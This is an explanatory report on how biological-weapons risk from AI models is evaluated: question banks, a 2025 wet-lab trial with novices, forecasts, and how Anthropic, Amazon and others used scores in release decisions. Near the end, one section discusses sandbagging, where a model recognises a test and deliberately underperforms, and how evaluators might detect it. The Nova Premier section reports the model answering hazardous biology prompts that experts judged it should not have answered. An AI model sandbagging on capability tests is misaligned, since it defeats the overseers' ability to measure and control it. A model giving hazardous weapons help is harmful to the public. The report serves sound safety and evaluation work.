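SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, agrees that such a trial is better evidence than any question bank. Its paper *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence into four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from the failures of past weapons programmes. Tests of models, including question banks, come next, followed by trials that measure whether people succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. The highest is an actual attack or a near miss. Even that might not be conclusive, because the first people to succeed with a model's help would probably have come close without it.

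Like cell experiments in drug development, question banks in this scheme are a cheap step between theory and trials on people, and researchers can repeat them often. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a test at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a good trial. But a test is not always cheaper to develop. METR puts the cost of the trial described below at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators save more later, when they rerun a finished bank on new models.

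The tests cost little to run, but their questions may measure the wrong thing. SecureBio concedes that the connection between scores and harm is poorly understood, and proposes using trials to establish it. Vaccine researchers look for "correlates of protection", immune responses that are easy to measure and predict whether a vaccine will work. SecureBio hopes to find "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Evaluators could then run a few expensive trials and rely on the cheap tests in between.

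### Eight weeks in a laboratory

SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough for the third tier. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it from June to August 2025 and published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board and gave input on some aspects of the design, but had no authority over it.

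Hong's team recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they knew more science than the English and film graduates in the written tests. All had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone.

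The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one in the next.

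Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

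People in the model group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers chose these models for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on LAB-Bench's protocol and cloning questions. The trial therefore tests fairly directly whether models that do well on question banks also help beginners do laboratory work.

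### What the participants achieved

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (cloning) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong's team chose the last row as the main result before the trial began. Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to models about 76% of the time.

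The model group came closest to showing a benefit in cell culture. Its lead of 13.5 points had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers had decided in advance to test only for a benefit, and testing for harm as well would have roughly doubled the P value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 17 points, with a P value of 0.025. That comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out may differ between the two groups. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and with fewer attempts.

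To count partial progress, Hong's team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. But the steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a small difference at the beginning carries through to the end. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

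The researchers also combined all five tasks into one estimate, an analysis they added after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners succeeded with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with a model, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The results are most consistent with a modest benefit, but they don't rule out a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit.

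### Too few finishers to rule out an effect

The main result depends on nine people. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups almost equal, and two more would have put the model group ahead.

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong's team had planned for 90% power, on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. With so few finishers, the power was much lower. Suppose models really double the odds of success. Starting from 6.6%, this would raise the success rate to

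$$\frac{2 \times 0.066/0.934}{1 + 2 \times 0.066/0.934} \approx 12\%$$

The researchers calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time. It would have a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17%. By the usual approximation, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

SecureBio warns that readers can mistake a trial that couldn't have detected an effect for one that found no risk. However, the trial is evidence against a very large benefit. If the planning assumption had been right, about 31 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

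Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. They could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so finishing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, 2% to 3% of each group would have finished. The actual shares were at least about twice that, so the finishers were probably a few unusually capable or persistent people. Someone who sets out to build a weapon may be more like them than like the average participant, and nine finishers are too few to show whether models help such people.

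### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the core sequence:

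| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without a model. People who do this work every day may underestimate how hard it is to learn. The differences between the groups could also be due to chance, because few virologists took part.

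Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered their estimates of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. They also estimated the chance if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median was then 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%, although the model group's success rate was five times the internet group's. The estimate rose by less partly because it included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

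### Why high scores brought so little help

The models in the trial included o3, which had beaten 94% of the virologists on SecureBio's test. Hong's team suggest that the test comes closer to measuring how much a model helps experts than how much it helps beginners. Specialists write its questions, and trained researchers can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. This could explain why other studies have found that models speed up the work of experienced scientists.

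In the cloning task, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and the participants, who were beginners, couldn't spot the mistakes. The model group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells can be more useful than a beginner's description of them. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation, since models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. But people in the laboratory trial who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who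 were struggling may have asked for more help, and because using a model more doesn't mean using it well.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some know-how, such as sterile technique or the look of healthy cells, is easier to show than to describe. The ranking may understate how much the models helped, though, because people who relied on them could split their votes among several. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

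The results for individual tasks don't fit the idea that models fail mainly at manual work. The model group led the internet group by 13.5 points on cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling. It did slightly worse than the internet group on cloning, even though much of that task is planning on a computer, where a model should be most useful. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that models would raise success by 27 points at cloning and by only 5 at cell culture.

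### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later went through the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why, and published their analysis in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). They concentrated on an early step that needs no manual skill, deciding which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and by what method.

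Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and 12 completed the task. Hong's team recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, but that count overstates how many had a workable plan, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people carrying out a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

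If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task, which is 32% of the model group instead of 16%. This is optimistic, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of those 29 failed. Bad advice and the difficulty of the laboratory work therefore both held people back, though the original figures had made the laboratory work look like almost the whole problem.

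These numbers describe only the model group. Wrong advice helps explain why models brought no advantage, but not why the task was hard in general, since most people without models failed at cloning too.

The trial's most troubling result for question banks is that models picked partly for their scores on written cloning problems gave beginners poor advice about cloning. A high score on well-posed questions evidently didn't guarantee a correct answer when a beginner described the same kind of problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written requests than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the old mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but a comparison of models alone can't show how many more beginners would finish.

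### Tacit knowledge, equipment and time

SecureBio's scientists have also challenged the idea that inexperience protects the public. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

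The trial supports the first part of their argument. Without a model or a teacher, 78% of the internet group learned to measure liquids accurately and 55% succeeded at cell culture. Hong's team say the cell culture result was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor. However, their planning figure was 53%, only two percentage points below the result.

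The low success rates on cloning and virus production show that basic skills were not enough to finish in the time available. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants weren't allowed to study the subject at home. A determined attacker could spend a year on it. Jia and colleagues would expect many more people to finish with that much time, but the trial can't show whether they are right. Their claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills is harder to test in public, because good evidence would have to describe the route.

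The two sides also count capable people differently. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. Jia and colleagues counter that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms. These figures measure different things, because many people with a biology degree can do simple laboratory work, but far fewer have the skills, materials and premises for every step in the chain.

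The trial barely tested the sceptics' argument about equipment. Participants worked in a laboratory that already had everything they needed, while an attacker would have to set one up without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the steps into a single project, and the researchers had simplified some of them, especially cloning. These conditions made the work easier than a real attempt, but the ban on outside help made it harder, since an attacker could ask a friend or hire someone with experience.

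Machines could make manual skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot, directed by programs that OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Another system, BioMARS, combines AI models with a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Assembling DNA and growing cells are versions of two of the trial's core tasks. For now, such equipment mainly changes the problem from learning a skill to getting access to a machine, which would help an organised group more than a person working alone.

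### Evidence from other laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more worrying results from two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

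These findings are compatible with the Active Site trial's results. Writing a workable plan is a desk task, like those on which Zhang and colleagues found large gains. Some novices in the trial, including people without models, also succeeded at hard tasks, so success with a model doesn't by itself show that the model made the difference.

Trained scientists seem to meet a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. If people who know how to question a model and check its answers also find it less useful there, beginners' mistakes can't fully explain the trial's result.

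Test designers have started to make written tasks more like laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what a scientist sees on an ordinary day. Using raw data addresses this weakness of question banks, but the model still receives the data directly and doesn't depend on a beginner to collect and describe them.

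New trials are slow by comparison. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28, too late to affect the result much. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR that the trial took four people more than a year, and that skilled staff are harder to find than money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using question banks to check models released in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

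No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. After learning the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of participants using a model to complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They predicted this before SecureBio and RAND showed how much of the cloning failure came from wrong advice on points that newer models get right. A second trial would test the forecasts and let evaluators compare scores with laboratory success a second time. With only one trial, they can't tell how much a further rise in scores should worry them.

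## How release decisions have used the scores

A company has to choose safeguards for a finished model without waiting for a second laboratory trial. Anthropic and Amazon have published the results behind such decisions in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the question-bank scores influenced them.

### Claude Opus 4: a risk that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets out AI Safety Levels (ASL), which require stronger safeguards at each level. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-4 covers models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

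In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards. It did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 level. It had intended most of its tests to rule a capability out, and Opus 4 did too well on some of them for that. These were the main biological results:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
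|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the internet-only score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human score on all four | Reached on three | Close |
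| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

The two multiple-choice tests had little influence on the outcome. Every Claude model in the comparison, including the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that threshold could not separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 missed the threshold only because it read scientific figures much worse than people do. But misreading graphs does not make a model that can correct a protocol much less useful to an attacker.

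Specialists marked the 33 weapons questions by hand. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each scored one question lower than two older Claude models, and Anthropic considers the marking unreliable. Even with a margin of error of about six questions, both models were clearly below the threshold.

The planning trial mattered more. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. All the plans contained critical errors. The Opus 4 average was about 2.5 times the internet-only average, which was within the acceptable limit of 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the risk.

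That caution was reasonable, because an average of 70% would have reached the limit and Anthropic gives both the 25% and the 63% an uncertainty of 13 points. If this is the spread between participants, the true ratio could be about 3.6. If it is a 95% margin, the ratio could be as high as about 4.4, and even Sonnet 4's could be 3.0, so the case for Sonnet 4's weaker safeguards also depended on other evidence, such as Deloitte's finding that it was clearly less capable than Opus 4.

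The upper threshold is harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25%, the average score of plans written without a model, is 125%. If the grading scale ends at 100%, a perfect plan would score only four times that average. The trial could then have cleared a model or left the question open, but it could not have shown a significant additional risk by Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave the company only high-level results.

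### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg studied the Opus 4 decision in their review for Epoch AI. They reported that question banks made up four of the ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These shares are based on small numbers of tests.

On most of the public question banks, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Scores on most of these banks were close to the maximum, which Ho and Berg call saturation, but scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were not.

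Anthropic seems to have used "saturated" differently for that test, to mean that models scored too high for the result to be reassuring. In the same document it calls a programming test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", although Opus 4 had passed that test in only 15 of 46 attempts. That was above the threshold, a 20% success rate. A question bank can be saturated in this sense while models still fail more than half its questions, and evaluators can still use it to compare models.

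Anthropic was the only developer in the review to publish thresholds for individual tests. Without published thresholds, readers can't tell what result would have changed a company's decision. But Anthropic's thresholds did not determine its decisions. Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards although it was below the threshold in the planning trial, and Sonnet 4 got the weaker ones although it was above the threshold on the virology test.

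Readers also rarely learn how one company's model would do on another's private tests. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had published o4-mini's result on Anthropic's planning trial. They add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay.

They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons. They still judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and were too limited to rule it out. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the developer. If inconclusive tests are a reason for safeguards, a company that has tested its model less thoroughly has at least as much reason to add them.

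### Nova Premier: gains of two and three points

Amazon took a different view of its most capable model in July 2025. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, explain why the company judged it safe for public release. Amazon's threshold for these weapons is a capability, not a test score: the model must be able to guide a non-expert, beyond what public tools offer, to reliably produce and deploy one. The researchers compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro:

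| Test | Items | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | 108 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

BioLP-Bench requires written answers about mistakes in laboratory protocols, which another model grades.

Krishna and colleagues call the WMDP gains "modest but reliable" without stating margins of error. If the two models' results were unrelated, the margin on the difference would be 2.9 points in biology and 6.6 in chemistry, larger than either gain. But both models answered the same items, so only the items that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. Let $b$ be the number that only Nova Premier got right and $c$ the number that only Nova Pro got right. By McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, the gain exceeds sampling error at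 the 95% level if

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 1.96^2 \approx 3.84$$

A two-point gap on the biology part is about 25 items, so $b-c$ is 25 and the models may disagree on at most 162 items, or 13% of the bank. A three-point gap on the chemistry part is about 12 items, so the models may disagree on at most 37, or 9%.

Krishna and colleagues don't report how often the two models disagreed, but a rough estimate comes from assuming that both guessed blindly at the items neither knew. Guessing alone would then make them disagree on about 8% of the biology items and 17% of the chemistry items. The biology gain could therefore be real, but the chemistry gain is probably within sampling error unless the two models tend to make the same guesses.

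The larger gain on ProtocolQA, 14 points, is more convincing. It amounts to about 15 of the 108 items and exceeds the margin of error, which would be 13 points even if the two models' results were unrelated. The gain on BioLP-Bench is about as large, but its 800 samples cover only 11 protocols, so they provide much less independent information than 800 unrelated samples would. WMDP scores hardly changed between the two models, although the new one was clearly better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

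The most worrying result came from a test by Nemesys Insights, which also worked on the biothreat benchmark framework, rather than from WMDP or ProtocolQA. Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts, leaving out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP, and had three specialists grade each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The specialists thought it should definitely not have answered 44 of those 78. On scales from 0 to 10, the direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for hazard.

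Nemesys Insights concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold. Amazon described the analysis as exploratory and released the model with existing safeguards because nobody had shown that it was above the threshold. Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was below Anthropic's threshold, a rule that can lead to the opposite decision on similar evidence.

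### Do hacking questions predict hacking?

Evaluators can check cybersecurity question scores against performance by letting a model attempt real hacking tasks on isolated computers. Krishna and colleagues gave Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova Pro a collection of public cybersecurity questions and 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on the questions but no better on the challenges. The researchers concluded that Nova Premier's greater knowledge had not made it more capable of carrying out attacks.

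With only 40 challenges, the comparison could easily miss a real improvement. If both models solved about 20% of them and their results were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be nearly 18 percentage points.

Amazon also had its safeguards switched on. Content filters stopped the model from finishing one challenge, and the researchers attribute several other incomplete attempts to caution. A lack of skill could also explain those attempts, so the flat success rate doesn't show whether caution or inability held the model back. METR reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research, noticed that filters had been active there too, and recommended repeating some of those tests without them.

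Meta's 2026 comparison of four open models was no clearer, because its two sets of practical tasks gave opposite results. Question scores and practical skill may still be linked, but the two companies' findings show that a developer can't safely infer one from the other.

By mid-2026 there was evidence from real systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that, according to a US official, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised exercise. Nobody could have inferred this from a question bank, because the models Meta tested had answered most of WMDP's hacking questions correctly but had not taken full control of any practice machine.

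Anthropic now directly measures skills such as developing exploits. On these tests, it found Claude Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Examining how a model was trained can't replace these tests, because hacking skill may come from general ability. Anthropic thinks this is probably the source of any such skill in Claude Opus 5, which it did not train specifically for hacking.

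The best available check on hazardous-knowledge questions comes from cybersecurity, where practical tests have largely replaced them. Biology has no equivalent of the isolated computer used for such tests. The two fields may also differ in how well questions predict performance, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, while most laboratory work still needs a person.

### Known and novel weapons

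Anthropic's 2026 assessments divide chemical and biological risk into two thresholds. CB-1 covers known weapons, and its wording closely follows the old ASL-3 threshold for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic defines it as a model's ability to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a new agent. Its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview already had separate automated tests for each threshold.

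When Claude Mythos 5.1 was assessed in September, the listed tests no longer included LAB-Bench or the 33 weapons questions, which left the Virology Capabilities Test as the only question bank. The model scored 58%, well over twice the expert average. In 2025 that average was the test's threshold, but Anthropic now treats it only as the point at which a score becomes "notable".

Anthropic had also updated its software for running the test. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. With the new version, they scored 55% and 59%, which reversed their order. The company doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they are within the margin of error for a test with this many questions.

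The test no longer has much effect on safeguards, and a higher virology score for Mythos 5.1 would not have changed them. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, so it assumes that its strongest models do. It protects them with programs that monitor conversations in real time, restrictions on who can bypass those programs, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against model theft. The company says that once these are in place, it may spend less time determining whether the model has crossed the threshold.

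For novel weapons, Anthropic relies mainly on people's judgement. Experts used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

In a defensive exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were not. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the specialists' teams, and the best plan from a non-specialist team beat one of the specialist plans on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A multiple-choice test could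 not have shown this effect, because it depends on people and the model working together for 16 hours.

Anthropic also uses design tasks that a program can grade. One asks models to design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares their results with those of 57 leading people in the field. It plans to drop an older DNA-design test because it doubts that a good result means the design would work.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts were likely to catch. Some of its quantities were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. These weaknesses matter less for known weapons, where a user can follow published work.

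### How close to the novel-weapons threshold?

The CB-2 decisions have become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and still restricted access to some biological capabilities. It kept the restrictions for Mythos 5.1 and then applied them to Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

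*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that, both here and in the Opus 4 case, Anthropic added safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The essay proposes a series of warning levels so that outsiders could see why a company acts when a model is between two thresholds. More levels would make such decisions easier to follow, but each would need its own evidence, and evaluators already struggle to place models relative to two thresholds.

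*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but criticises the conclusion for depending on the subjective ratings of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. It also estimates that people doing the RNA task had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. It finds no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organisation to check the chemical and biological findings before release, although the company had done so for other risks.

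In November, Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's biological findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

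Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what number would have changed it. He describes such assessments as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A question bank with a fixed threshold would at least supply that number, but Anthropic's fixed thresholds of 2025 did not settle its decisions either.

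### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has kept a numerical threshold for a written test. The threshold is the experts' consensus score on its private tacit-knowledge questions. Readers can see how far a model is from this threshold, which they can't do with Anthropic's expert ratings. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra declined so many of the questions that its true ability could be above or below the threshold.

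Google DeepMind relied on question banks more than any other developer in Ho and Berg's review. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered two internal and three external tests, mostly multiple choice, and gave no thresholds for them. The company had earlier aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. A later version of its policy stresses regular testing but seems to have dropped those intervals.

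The three companies have similar lower thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3, OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's first critical capability level all concern whether a model could meaningfully help people with a moderate scientific background and few resources. The companies differ mainly in the evidence they accept. Without shared private tests, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passes at one company would have passed at another.

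### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Grading programs usually count a refusal or a filtered reply as a wrong answer, which can hide knowledge the model has. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower Mythos 5.1's results in red-teaming, in trials with people and on automated tests for known weapons. For this reason, several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could on a small share of the biology tasks.

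A helpful-only version is a different model from the one the company releases, and it isn't always the stronger one. Anthropic found that the finished versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than the helpful-only ones on one of the long virology tasks. Testing both versions and using the higher score is the safer way to rule out a capability.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. On SecureBio's questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its best answers out of 30 attempts averaged 81%. Anthropic preferred the 45% figure because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. The higher figure still shows that the model can often produce a good answer within 30 attempts, which would matter to someone able to check the answers.

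Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to detect. A model may recognise a test and give worse answers than it could, perhaps because its training rewarded low scores on such questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers sandbagging and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Evaluators could spot a crude attempt to underperform on a multiple-choice test. Blind guessing on WMDP's 408 chemistry items gives about 25%, plus or minus 4 points, so a model that scored 10% would have to know many of the right answers to avoid them. But a model that aimed for 50% would look like one that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. To detect that, evaluators would need other evidence, such as much better results on closely related questions or a sudden improvement after a little further training.

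### Harder tests or no written tests

Righetti's case for harder tests is stronger now that the leading models pass the tests developers used in 2025. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also argues that evaluations run by people may become impractical as models improve faster and companies have less time before each release. It calls for new automated tests of the obstacles an attacker would still face in obtaining a catastrophic weapon.

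Difficulty alone doesn't make a test useful for deciding whether to release a model. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10% on their questions about engineering organisms, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41%. Anthropic still thought its models were far from being able to help state weapons programmes, and it couldn't say what score would have changed its mind. It took a score similar to the previous model's as weak reassurance.

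Anthropic acknowledged that models can cross an important threshold unnoticed if they improve gradually. The margin of error on these questions was about 8 points, so five successive models could each score 4 points higher than the one before and be judged similar to it, even though the total gain would be 20 points. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare each new model with a fixed level, ideally one based on what capable attackers can already do.

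A low score is good evidence for releasing a weak model, provided that its developer has tried hard to get its best performance. This holds despite the argument that no written test, however hard, can justify a release, because an attack also requires equipment, materials and physical work. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real-world conditions.

The argument is much stronger for models that score above the experts. Passing a written test can't show that such a model is harmless, and the barriers the test leaves out may or may not stop an attacker. Ho and Berg think laboratory studies, perhaps run every six months, could provide much stronger evidence, but even those might not settle the question.

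Anthropic's case for releasing its strongest models no longer depends on their being unable to help with known weapons. The company says its safeguards keep the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area low, though not negligible. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably get almost the same score on a biology test with their safeguards switched off, yet Anthropic offers one to everyone and the other only to approved organisations. Whether that is safe depends on how well the filters and access checks work, which a biology test can't measure.
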